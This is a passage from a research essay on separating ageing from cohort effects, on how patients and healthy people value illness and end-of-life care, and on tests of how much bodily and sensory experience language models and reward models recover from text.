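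Elder's comparison of two groups illustrates all four principles. One group was 167 people from Oakland born in 1920 and 1921, and the other was 214 people from Berkeley born in 1928 and 1929. The Oakland children were about ten when their fathers' incomes collapsed, and old enough to help at home. The Berkeley children were toddlers who depended on their parents for everything. Elder expected the younger group to suffer more, and a series of studies found that it did, especially among boys. Yet many people in both groups did well after going to college, marrying happily or joining the armed forces.

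The Depression also influenced what some of them wanted. According to Elder and Giele, girls from families that lost a lot of money took on household duties and grew up hoping to become homemakers. Girls from families that escaped the losses were more likely to get further education and to find satisfaction in combining paid work with family life. Two women of the same age from the same town could therefore have wanted different things later in life because only one of their fathers kept his job in 1931, and their birth year alone would not reveal that difference. The groups were small and entirely Californian, and the families that lost money may have differed in other ways too.

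Karl Mannheim had made a similar point in a 1928 essay on generations. He argued that people born in the same years share only a position in history. They become a generation in the full sense if the same upheaval draws them in, and it affects them most when they are young and still forming their first picture of the world. They interpret later events through that picture. Members of the same generation may still respond to the upheaval in opposite ways.

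The break-up of the Soviet Union produced a case of this kind. Elder and Giele describe a study, *Paths of a Generation*, that followed pupils in 15 Soviet regions from their last year of school, between 1983 and 1985, to 1999 and beyond. The pupils were in their twenties when the country broke up. Estonia adopted a market economy, Belarus kept the old command economy, and Tajikistan fell back on rural exchange. The young Estonians became the most prosperous, while many young people from Belarus lost ground. Within regions, ambition and success at school predicted later status and income better than family background did. These results concern careers, not values, so they support Mannheim only in part. But they do show that people born in the same year, who went through the same school system and saw the same state collapse, can still have very different experiences to draw on in old age.

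### Why surveys cannot separate ageing from history

The 70-year-olds in the Global Preference Survey were born around 1942 and the 20-year-olds around 1992. If the older group is less willing to take risks, the reason may be 50 more years of life (an age effect) or a childhood in the 1940s (a cohort effect). Falk and colleagues point out that willingness to take risks falls with age both inside and outside the OECD, although people in the two groups of countries have lived through very different histories. That makes ageing the likelier explanation. But people born later have been healthier and better educated almost everywhere, so a worldwide cohort effect remains possible.

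Repeating the survey for decades would seem to solve the problem, because researchers could then compare 70-year-olds born in 1942 with 70-year-olds born in 1972. It doesn't, because the second comparison brings in the year of the survey, and with it period effects such as a war or a recession. Anyone who knows two of the three dates can work out the third:

age = year of survey − year of birth

Suppose that a person's score on some value depends on all three in a straight line, with slopes a, p and c:

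score = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year + constant

Since age − survey year + birth year is always zero, adding any multiple of it, say s, changes nothing:

score = (a + s) × age + (p − s) × survey year + (c + s) × birth year + constant

*Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general version of this proof. Infinitely many other sets of slopes fit the data exactly as well as the ones a researcher finds, and a larger sample doesn't rule them out.

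In an invented example, researchers ask people in 2006 and again in 2026 how important it is to them to stay in their own home, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both times the average is 50 among 40-year-olds, 60 among 60-year-olds and 70 among 80-year-olds. Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The more natural one is that people become 5 points more attached to their homes with each decade of age. The other is that ageing has no effect, but people care 5 points less for each decade later they were born, while changing times, perhaps a run of nursing-home scandals, make everyone care 5 points more per decade. The 40-year-olds of 2006 then reach 60 by 2026 because the times have changed, and the 40-year-olds of 2026 average 50 because the effect of their later birth cancels the effect of the times.

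The table shows both accounts and a third. The last column gives the score that today's 40-year-olds will reach at 80, in 2066, if the times have no further effect.

| Account | Effect of ageing ten years | Effect of ten calendar years | Effect of being born ten years later | Today's 40-year-olds at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing only | +5 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Times and generations | 0 | +5 | −5 | 50 |
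| All three | +10 | −5 | +5 | 90 |

If every trend continues, all three accounts predict a score of 70 in 2066. Their predictions differ only if something changes, and much usually does in 40 years. Someone planning nursing homes for 2066 would need to know which account is true, but could not find out from the two surveys.

Researchers can get a single answer by adding an assumption. For example, assuming that birth year has no effect produces the *ageing only* account. But any such assumption builds part of the answer into the analysis, as *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* argues in connection with autism statistics. The paper cites a dispute in which a critic showed that the method used could just as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

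### What panels and generations add

Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, are also subject to the identity. In the invented example, a panel would show each person gaining 5 points a decade, as all three accounts predict. Elder and Giele also note that panels covering most of a lifetime are very rare. One researcher had to combine a panel that followed Americans from their teens to their mid-40s with another that began at age 50, although the two panels covered different birth cohorts.

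Panels are much better at showing the effects of particular events. Researchers can interview people born in the same year, all in the same year, and compare those who have lost a spouse since the last interview with those who have not. Age, period and cohort are the same for everyone, so they can't explain a difference. The earlier interviews also show whether the two groups differed before the bereavement. The evidence can therefore be much firmer for values that come from widowhood, illness or having children than for values that come from age itself. The same method applies to preferences about the end of life, which depend heavily on health.

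The identity also affects only straight-line trends, so researchers can detect bends and sudden jumps without extra assumptions. If young people's choice of company changes between one spring and the next, as in Jiang and Carstensen's surveys, ageing by a year is not a plausible reason. Elder and Giele describe a more gradual change in a panel of American school leavers, who became much more realistic about jobs during young adulthood. A straight-line trend in the economy would not explain a change concentrated in those years.

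Another way to choose between accounts is to use a theory about when people change. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, which follows Mannheim, people's outlook is most open to change in their late teens and early twenties and fairly stable afterwards. The best-known evidence comes from Bennington College in Vermont. Many women who arrived there from conservative families in the 1930s became more liberal as students, and in the 1980s they were still more liberal than comparable women. If the hypothesis is right, differences between people of 50 and people of 80 are mostly cohort effects.

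Socioemotional selectivity theory predicts that priorities change late in life, as people see less time ahead. The assumption that values settle by 25 may be reasonable for party loyalty, but it is a poor one here because it would lead a researcher to rule out late changes before looking at the data. The two ideas can both be true if they apply to different things. For example, a woman could keep her politics from 1962 while her wish for new acquaintances fades at 75.

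Generational replacement can change a society's average values even if no individual's values change. Suppose that 70% of people born before some date think children should take in their ageing parents, and 40% of people born later think so. When each group makes up half the population, 55% of the public agree. Once deaths and births have reduced the older group to a fifth of the population, 46% agree. Researchers can check for replacement by following each birth cohort through repeated surveys. If the cohorts' averages stay level while the overall average falls, replacement explains the fall. If a cohort's own average moves, the cause may be ageing or the times, and the identity again makes it hard to tell which.

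### The same problem in a collection of text

Every document in a model's training text was written on some date by an author of some age, so the identity should apply to that text too. The following is an inference from when people began to write online, not a count of authors' ages in any real training set.

Suppose that nearly all of a model's training text was written between 1996 and 2026. People who wrote at age 80 in those years were born between 1916 and 1946, and people who wrote at 20 were born between 1976 and 2006. No birth year appears in both groups, and the text covers at most 30 years of anyone's life. Today's 80-year-olds were 20 in 1966, and most of what they wrote then was on paper that nobody has scanned. Today's 30-year-olds won't turn 80 until 2076. The model therefore learns how old people differ from young people mostly by comparing generations, much as it would from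 a single survey.

Real collections reach further back because they include digitised books, newspapers and letters. The benefit is limited, since few people published anything in 1966 and those who did were not typical. Memoirs also cover the missing years, but a woman who describes her twenties at 80 does so with 60 years of hindsight. Text also often lacks details that survey researchers record, such as each person's age and the interview date. A forum post about care homes, for example, often gives no clue to its writer's age.

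Confusing the effects of ageing with those of history does little harm to the woman of 84. A model that advises her needs information about what people of her age and generation want now. Recent writing by her contemporaries reflects both influences, so the model does not have to separate them. The harm is greater when someone asks about the distant future. A man of 30 might ask a chatbot whether he will regret moving far from his siblings when he is old. The model can draw on what old people have written about their siblings, but most of those writers grew up in larger families and without video calls. Their writing does not show how much of the regret came with age and how much with their generation.

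An older human adviser has different evidence. A woman of 84 has followed one person, herself, from 20 to old age, though she has to rely on memory for the early part. A collection covering 30 years can't follow anybody for that long. But she can't separate the effects of ageing from those of history either, because she has grown old only once and in one period. If the man of 30 asked her the same question, she could tell him how her own feelings changed, but she too would be guessing about people born in 1996.

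## Studies comparing people who live with illness and old age with people who imagine them

Anyone who advises a sick or very old person without being in the same position has to guess at some of what that person wants. Healthy doctors and close relatives often guess wrong. Researchers have measured the size and direction of these errors, and their results are a fairer standard for a language model than being right every time. They have also found that patients' own wishes change, which limits how accurate any adviser could be.

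### What a year of illness is worth

Health economists often need to compare very different treatments, such as a hip replacement and a cancer drug. To do so, they give each state of health a number, called a health-state valuation, which is usually 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. A popular way to obtain these valuations is the time trade-off.

Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, used a typical version. Each respondent read cards that described a person's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, with no problems, some problems or severe problems in each. Three levels of five things make 3⁵ = 243 possible states. The respondent imagined living in one of these states for ten years and then dying, and compared that with a shorter life in full health. A computer program varied the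 length of the shorter life until the respondent found the two equally good. If every year counts the same, ten years in a state with value v are worth 10v, and x years in full health are worth x. So:

v = x / 10

In an invented example, a card describes a health state with some pain and some problems walking. Ruth is 64 and has had arthritis for 20 years. She finds ten years in this state as good as nine years in full health, so she would give up one year of life to avoid it and values it at 0.9. Daniel is 40 and healthy. He would give up three of the ten years, so he values the state at 0.7.

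When respondents think a state is worse than death, the usual method is to offer them a life with 10 − t years in the state followed by t years in full health, and to find the t at which they consider this life as good as dying at once. At that point (10 − t)v + t = 0, so v = −t / (10 − t). This value can fall far below −1, so Krabbe and colleagues used a standard correction that rescales it to −t / 10.

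### How far apart patients and the public are

Real patients and healthy people often differ in the same direction as Ruth and Daniel. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, about 200 people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and 221 members of the public valued the same four descriptions. For severe disease, the patients' average was 0.73 and the public's was 0.65. For severe disease with fistulas, which are abnormal channels that open near the anus, the averages were 0.69 and 0.59. The groups agreed almost exactly on the two milder states.

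When asked about severe disease, 30% of patients but only 10% of the public were unwilling to give up any time to be rid of it. If those people are left out, the reported figures imply an average of 0.61 in both groups. With fistulas, the remaining averages are 0.57 and 0.55. So nearly the whole gap between the groups' averages came from the larger share of patients who refused to shorten their lives. Some of them may have found life with Crohn's good enough, while others may have disliked the idea of bargaining with years of life. The figures don't show how many had each reason.

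Across many diseases, the gap between patients' and the public's valuations is smaller and less regular. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) pooled earlier studies and reached the conclusion in their title, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), in *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, pooled 40 comparisons from 30 studies and found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the two groups overlap by 92%, as much as 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds do in how much they trust other people.

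How patients' values compare with the public's depends largely on whether patients judge a description or their own lives. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, cites a review in which the two groups gave almost identical values to described states, although patients gave lower values than the public in studies that used the time trade-off. But patients gave higher values when they judged their own health and the public had to imagine it. The comparison also varies with the illness. According to *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer*, the public gave lower values than survivors of thyroid cancer did, whereas in another study the public gave higher values than people with bowel or breast cancer did.

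Krabbe and colleagues think the measurement method causes much of the gap. They interviewed 48 people with cancer and 27 with rheumatoid arthritis, and compared them with 212 members of the Dutch public. Everyone judged the same 17 health states, described on cards. They ranked the cards from best to worst, placed them all on a thermometer-like scale, and then valued them one at a time with the time trade-off. The researchers included each patient's own state among the cards without telling the patient.

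The three groups ranked the health states in almost the same order. On the thermometer, cancer patients' values were on average 0.05 below the public's, and arthritis patients' were 0.01 above. With the time trade-off, cancer patients' values were 0.07 above the public's, and arthritis patients' were 0.12 above. Krabbe and colleagues conclude that the public can stand in for patients as long as people compare many states side by side. They object that the time trade-off measures both how bad a state is and how much someone minds losing years. The patients were also about 20 years older than the public sample, so "ten years" may have meant something different to them.

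Badia and colleagues found a gap without using the time trade-off. In their study, which Krabbe and colleagues cite, chronically ill people placed poor health states higher on the thermometer than the public did, even after allowing for age and education. Krabbe and colleagues respond that the scores had not been rescaled so that "dead" stood at 0 for everyone. Krabbe and colleagues' own study included only 75 patients, who were both older and sicker than the public sample, so we can't tell whether age or illness made them reluctant to trade.

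People's attitudes to losing years of life make it harder to measure health alone. But the 84-year-old woman with heart failure has to decide how much time at home she would give up for a chance of a longer life, so her attitude is the main thing an adviser needs to know. If Krabbe and colleagues are right, outsiders can judge fairly well which of two health states a patient would find worse, but are less reliable at judging how many years of life she would give up to escape it.

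### What healthy people leave out

People with disabilities report being about as happy as other people, although most people without disabilities imagine that disabled people's lives must be miserable. Researchers call this the disability paradox. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, attributes the paradox mainly to adaptation, which healthy people underestimate.

Adaptation includes several kinds of change, and only some of them alter what a person values. Jølstad uses a list from Paul Menzel and colleagues, in which people develop new skills, such as getting about in a wheelchair, and swap old activities for new ones. They may also change their goals, lower their expectations, or come to think differently about what health is. A paralysed cyclist who takes up wheelchair exercise because he still wants to be fit has kept the same values, and an outsider who knew about wheelchair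 sport could have predicted his choice. Someone who used to care most about competition and now cares most about her garden has changed her values, which is harder to foresee.

In *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (2017), Brazier, Rowen and colleagues add that healthy people tend to imagine the onset of a condition rather than life with it years later. When they read about blindness, for example, they think of going blind, not of an ordinary day ten years later. They also concentrate on what the description mentions and forget the rest of life, such as friends, meals and music.

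Patients may also understand the same words differently than healthy people do. Brazier and colleagues mention someone with a spinal cord injury who took a question about walking to be about "wheeling". Others judge their health against what they expect at their age, or against other patients, and so give a high score to a state that a healthy person would score low. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from differences in how people use the scale. The time trade-off also requires patients to imagine full health, which someone who has had lung disease for 25 years may find as hard as a healthy person finds imagining lung disease.

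The patients who answer are also not typical. Brazier and colleagues note that the sickest people are often unable or unwilling to take part, and that it can be unethical to ask someone with an incurable illness to trade years of life. In one Swedish survey of about 46,000 people who valued their own health, only about 0.1% had the worst level of mobility. The average therefore comes mostly from people who are coping, and these people probably also write most of what sick people write.

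The public sometimes rates a condition as less bad than the people who have it do. Jølstad argues that people adapt poorly to some conditions, especially chronic pain and depression, and reports that people with depression value their own health lower than the public does. He cites Daniel Kahneman's explanation that people normally stop paying attention to a steady situation, but pain and depression keep drawing their attention. In the Swedish survey, anxiety and depression lowered people's valuations of their own health more than anything else on the card. Another study compared 3,376 patients with about 3,000 members of the public. The patients lowered their valuations more than the public did for anxiety and depression, but less for pain and poor mobility. The evidence is therefore mixed on pain but consistent on depression, and an adviser who has learned only that "people adapt" would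 make a serious mistake with a depressed patient.

Researchers have named and described all of these errors in print, so a reader can correct for some of them without falling ill. A healthy person who has read Jølstad should rate life in a wheelchair higher and life with depression lower. But the correction applies to groups, so an adviser can't use it to predict whether a particular patient will adapt.

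### Whose valuations should count

The gap matters in practice because health services use these values to decide which treatments to pay for. They multiply the years people spend in a state of health by the value of that state to get quality-adjusted life years. A drug that gives someone ten more years with severe Crohn's disease yields 6.5 quality-adjusted life years by the public's value for the disease and 7.3 by the patients' value. A cure that removes the disease for ten years yields 3.5 by the public's value and 2.7 by the patients'. Using patients' values therefore raises the estimated benefit of treatments that keep sick people alive and lowers that of treatments that would make them well.

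Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, collected the arguments from 82 articles. Writers who favour using patients' valuations say that patients know what the illness is like and that the public ignores how people adapt to it. Writers who favour the public's valuations say that taxpayers or insurance members pay for care, and that patients have an interest in the outcome. Some writers treat adaptation as knowledge that the public lacks, and others as a distortion in patients' answers. National agencies were also divided when Helgesson and colleagues wrote. The agency that assesses treatments for England and Wales recommended the public's valuations of health states described to them, while its Swedish counterpart preferred valuations from people living in those states.

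The economist Amartya Sen makes the best argument against relying on answers from people who have adapted to their condition. He argues that people get used to poverty and oppression, and that their contentment is no reason to leave them there. Jølstad accepts this as a point about fairness, but replies that a poor and cheerful person is still better off than a poor and miserable one. He adds that ignoring adaptation also means ignoring the extra suffering of people who can't adapt. He proposes measuring how easily people adapt to each illness, and counting those that are harder to adapt to as more severe.

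This dispute is about public money, so an adviser to one patient can ignore most of it. An adviser wouldn't tell the 84-year-old woman to accept an operation because the Dutch public values her condition at 0.6. But the question of adaptation does apply to her, because she dreads the nursing home now and might adapt if she moved there. The adviser has to decide whether to mention this, and how much to emphasize it, when she doesn't yet feel the way she might after adapting. It seems fair to tell her that many people find such changes easier than they expected, and then to leave the choice to her.

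### How long wishes near the end of life last

If living through illness teaches people new preferences, their wishes should change as they get sicker. Researchers have tested this by repeatedly asking the same people what they want, and the results seem at first to contradict one another.

*Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) studied 5,646 older people in a long-running American panel who had reported, in two waves of interviews, whether their living will asked doctors to limit treatment. Over eight years, 700 of them, about one in eight, reported a change in this instruction. People whose pain had got worse had 3.77 times the odds of switching to limited treatment, and lower odds of switching the other way. People rarely revise these legal documents, so some whose living will stayed the same may have changed their minds.

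Dutch figures suggest even less change. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 5,000 people who had written an advance directive, a document setting out the care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Every 18 months, the researchers asked them whether anything important had happened, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their views about the end of life. Each time, about 97% or 98% of those who had been through such an event said their views were the same or stronger.

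But these people belonged to associations with firm positions on dying, and only about 7% of the Dutch population has such a document. They also had to remember what they used to think. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* that false memories of earlier preferences are surprisingly common, so someone who has changed her mind may sincerely say that she has always felt this way.

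Studies that compare successive answers from seriously ill people find far more change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. However, the review counted a patient as unstable after a single change, so the share was bound to rise with the number of interviews. If each patient had a 15% chance of changing between one interview and the next, 15% would count as unstable after two interviews and 62% after seven. Among the better studies, the share of unstable patients was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview.

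Murali and colleagues also looked at which factors were associated with changes in patients' preferences. Nine of the studies tested age, and none found an association. Health, mood and patients' understanding of their prognosis were associated with change in several studies, though not always in the same direction. These results fit better with the idea that people learn these preferences from particular events, such as a bad month in hospital, than with the idea that they learn them simply by living longer. But the patients were all seriously ill, so a 50-year-old among them may have had as little time left as an 80-year-old.

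The cohort most similar to the woman of 84 comes from South London. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) followed 82 frail people with a median age of 84 who had recently been acutely ill. Three times in six months, participants rated six aims of care from 0 to 4 and named the most important one. Depending on the interview, between 32% and 43% rated extending life as important (3 or 4). For each of the other five aims, which included independence, comfort and staying out of hospital, the share was between 68% and 89%. Ratings of extending life clustered at the two ends of the scale, so an adviser who assumed an average amount of interest in it would be wrong about most participants.

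This can be consistent with the answers of the Crohn's patients who would not give up a day of life, since the two groups differed in age and were asked different questions. Someone may find her present life too good to shorten in exchange for better health, and still not want doctors to lengthen it if that meant losing comfort or independence. An outsider who had learned only one of these facts about sick people would predict the other badly.

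For the five popular aims, between 80% and 86% of participants kept their ratings within one point throughout, and 61% did for extending life. But 82% changed their choice of the single most important aim at least once. When five aims all matter a great deal, a bad night or a good visit may be enough to change which one a person ranks first. The woman who ranked independence first could therefore choose a different aim in three months, even if she cares about independence as much as ever.

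These results also limit how accurate a prediction can be. People in this cohort named the same top aim in consecutive interviews, 12 weeks apart, only 34% of the time. A daughter, doctor or model that guessed the top aim correctly in 34% of cases would be as accurate as the patient's own answer from 12 weeks earlier. Predictions of the ratings could reasonably be expected to be much more accurate.

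Etkind and colleagues interviewed 17 of the participants at length to find out why their wishes held or shifted. Wishes tended to stay steady when people had support from family or had experienced care, whether good or bad. One man in his late eighties connected going into hospital with losing dignity and independence, and said that "by losing that, you lose something from life". Wishes usually changed when people became aware that their health had changed. *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer* describes a similar pattern in 29 people. Three of the 14 in a late phase of the disease put extending life first, compared with seven of the 15 in an early phase. The groups were tiny, but far more people changed their goals during the study in the late phase (12 of 14) than in the early phase (four of 15).

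There is little research on people this old. Robinson and colleagues found 40 studies of how older people's end-of-life preferences develop, and only two aimed to recruit people over 80. More than half of the measurements concerned particular treatments, such as resuscitation, and few researchers asked open questions about what mattered most to people. Nearly all the studies came from North America and Europe. A model trained on this whole literature would therefore have read far more about whether Americans of 70 want a ventilator than about what people of 84 hope for.

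### How well relatives guess

When patients can no longer speak for themselves, doctors usually turn to a husband, wife or child. To test how well relatives know what a patient would want, researchers describe an imagined medical crisis to the patient, ask which treatments he or she would choose, and then ask a relative to predict the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues reviewed such studies and found that relatives and other surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

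That is less impressive than it sounds, because patients' answers are not evenly split. *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 5,373 older Americans, whose average age was 77. They were asked to imagine being seriously ill at the end of their lives. In one scenario they were in constant, severe pain with a clear mind, and in the other they felt no pain but could not speak, walk or recognise anyone. Of the respondents, 69% would have refused life-prolonging treatment in both scenarios, 5% only in the pain scenario, and 16% only in the disability scenario.

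A stranger who guessed "refuse" for everyone would therefore have been right for 74% of these people in the pain scenario and 85% in the disability scenario. The relatives in the earlier studies faced other questions, some of which probably divided patients more evenly, so they may not have done worse than this stranger would have on the same questions. Still, an accuracy figure means little unless we also know how often the most common answer is right. This applies equally to a model's predictions of patients' choices and to proposals for AI surrogates.

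Most people in this survey were not near death, so they too were imagining what they would want. Skolarus and colleagues compared the answers with later insurance records and found that people who said they would accept treatment did not receive more of it than others. The main exception was that those who would have accepted it in both scenarios were more likely to die in hospital. Some people may have changed their minds when the time came, and others may never have had the chance to choose. A surrogate who predicted the survey answers perfectly might still have misjudged what some of these people wanted in their last month.

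Relatives have known the patient for decades, but they have rarely been as old or as ill. Their errors about what the patient values could come from a lack of information or from a lack of that experience. A daughter may not know that her mother has stopped caring about a long life because they have never discussed it, and one conversation would correct that. Or she may have heard it but not quite believed it.

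### Taking the view of someone older

A daughter who doubts what her mother says may be judging by her own outlook, and people's age may affect how they imagine others. *Impact of Aging on Empathy*, a review, describes a study in which 20 adults aged 18 to 29 and 20 aged 64 to 88 took other people's perspectives in stories. The older group used more positive words.

This fits older people's general tendency to focus on the positive, so each group may have projected some of its own outlook onto other people. But each group had only 20 people, so the result could be due to chance, and more positive words aren't necessarily more accurate. Questionnaires also don't suggest that people generally get better at seeing other points of view as they age. In the same review, older adults rated themselves lower than younger adults on understanding others' feelings in four studies, higher in one and about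 the same in another.

Young people seem to have some trouble taking an older person's point of view. In *You Are Old, but Are You Out?*, young adults who considered people their own age scored 26.5 on average for perspective-taking, and those who considered older people scored 24.9. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so many in the second group scored above the first group's average. The scores reflect how readily participants took the other point of view, and a young person who does so readily may still misjudge what an older person wants.

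Imagining old age can change how much people care about older people, whether or not it helps them understand older people more accurately. In *Imagining the Future Aged Self Reduces Ageism*, some participants imagined themselves in old age and others thought about their present selves. Those who imagined being old were more willing to put older people's welfare first, though how much more depended on whether the choice involved gains or losses. The exercise taught them nothing new about what any older person wanted, so in the terms used for models, it changed their weighting without adding to their knowledge.

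## Tests of how much bodily experience text conveys

Language models have only read about being tired, sore or out of breath. To test how much text conveys about these experiences, researchers mostly ask models and people the same questions about single words. Researchers learn a good deal about meaning this way, but what a word means to people is only loosely connected with what people want.

### Rating words by sense and movement

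*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,442 English words that people had rated in two earlier projects. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated qualities such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine each word was. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experienced what each word refers to through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands or legs, and through six senses, including interoception, the sense of what is going on inside the body.

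The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. At first the models answered the Lancaster questions by saying they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing.

For each question, the researchers ranked the words by people's average rating and by the model's, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.93 on how good or bad things are, 0.76 on touch and 0.66 on actions with the hands and arms. Across the four models, agreement was generally highest on questions that did not mention the body, lower on the senses, and often lowest on movement.

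People also disagree with one another, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual raters as well as those raters agreed among themselves. They found no sign that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions that did not mention the body. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4. On interoception, the sensing of what happens inside the body, GPT-4 fell short of people by only about 0.1 standard deviations, while the other three models fell short by between 1.8 and 4.1. Matching individual raters is an easier standard than matching the average of many people, because one person's ratings are noisy. Still, GPT-4 had learned fairly well which words go with internal sensations.

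Xu, Peng and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with its older GPT-3.5, and Google's Gemini with its older PaLM 2. The newer models had trained on pictures as well as text, and the older ones on text alone. The newer models improved more on questions that had more to do with vision. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in OpenAI's gains and 26% in Google's. Ratings of touch also improved, although none of the models had a sense of touch. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so the comparison can't show that pictures caused the gains.

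The results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe in writing how they move, or because people have to make a movement to know what it involves. More text would help only in the first case.

A training experiment suggests that a model can make up much of the shortfall without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings of some 2,400 English words. They then measured whether words that people rated similarly also got similar ratings from the model. The training raised this agreement from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on only Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, and even improved the model's ratings of movement. Both kinds of training still depended on people with bodies, who supplied their ratings as numbers.

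The same experiment raises doubts about what rating tests measure. Wu and colleagues found that training the model on questions and answers instead of ratings improved its ratings very little. Before any extra training, the model's ratings of how visual things are had almost no relation to people's, even though much writing describes what things look like. Some of the original gap may therefore come from how models use a rating scale.

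### What comes to mind unprompted

People can also show what a word means to them by listing whatever it brings to mind. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave this task to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They asked for four answers to each of 293 abstract nouns from an earlier study of German speakers. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as example answers for "sympathy". A hug is something people can sense, friends are a social situation, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only an association.

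For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers of each kind, then correlated the models' shares with people's. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a correlation of 0.375, compared with an expected correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models gave more associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states less often.

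The same 21 models then rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they associated each word with human emotion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling as 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the model was either somewhat below human level or almost at it.

Comparing the two tasks helps separate what a model knows from what it uses without being asked. A model that had never learned which words relate to feelings would fail both. These models do well when the question mentions feelings, but bring feelings up too rarely when it doesn't. This resembles the difference between knowing a value and giving it weight, but the resemblance is only suggestive because listing associations is very different from giving advice.

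The size of the gap is also less certain than it appears. In the first experiment, people answered in German and the models in English. A second experiment used English for both, and the result was similar, with a best score of 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.91. But its instructions asked for clues that would help a partner guess the word, and warned against listing whatever came to mind, so it didn't test spontaneous associations. The sorting of answers into kinds also differed, since a language model sorted the models' answers and the original research teams sorted people's. Two human coders in the German study agreed on only 77% of answers, and the ceiling of 0.97 doesn't account for such disagreement. When a person re-sorted the answers of three models, the scores hardly changed, so differences in sorting probably explain only a small part of the gap.

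The gap extends beyond feelings and abstract ideas to concrete words, on which no model scored above 0.53, although the human ceiling was again above 0.9. Models generally seem to list different things than people do, and a shortage of bodily experience is only one possible reason.

Movement was again a weak point on the rating scales. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on the one scale about movement, but the much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69. If text lacked the information, a smaller model should not do so much better. The larger models may have understood the question differently.

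### Learning about a sense at second hand

People born blind are the natural human comparison. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or partially sighted understood and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. The people in these studies must have learned much of this from what others said, as the colour-blind vision scientist Knut Nordby did.

But blind people still have their other senses. A blind child who hears that red is a warm colour knows what warmth is, and Xu, Peng and colleagues note that touch and inner sensations are related to visual knowledge. These studies therefore show that people can learn about a missing sense through language when they have other senses to build on. A model trained only on text has no senses, yet Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and others in which such models recovered some of the relations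 people perceive between colours.

The best evidence that text alone can produce human-like concepts comes from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked the model Llama 3 70B to name objects from descriptions, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". It was right about 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

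The researchers then examined the model's internal activity as it processed each description, and treated two objects as similar if they produced similar patterns. In an earlier study, people had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The model's patterns predicted their choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for an older method based on word statistics. The patterns also corresponded closely to activity in people's brains. So the model had learned some of the similarities people notice when they look at objects, without ever having seen any.

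These results are evidence against the idea that a learner needs a body to have anything like human concepts. They are weaker evidence about illness, because the pictures showed objects. Anyone can point to an object and check what others call it, but nobody else can check a patient's breathlessness in that way.

### Where reward models rank breathing

Reward models, which score answers during preference training, give more direct evidence about values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models with visitors to the website EloEverything. The site shows visitors two items with pictures and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million such choices among about 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question asking for the single greatest thing, person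 or concept ever.

People ranked "Breathing" about 17th, while the reward models ranked it 321st on average and ranked answers such as "Unconditional love" higher. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that models may have blind spots because they learn about value from language, without the experience of having a body.

That explanation fits "Breathing" but fits the rest of the list poorly. "Universe" fell from 1st to 320th and "Gravity" from 7th to 320th. "Electronics" fell from 78th to 3,966th, and having a body gives people no special insight into electronics. Even after falling to 321st, "Breathing" is still in the top 5%.

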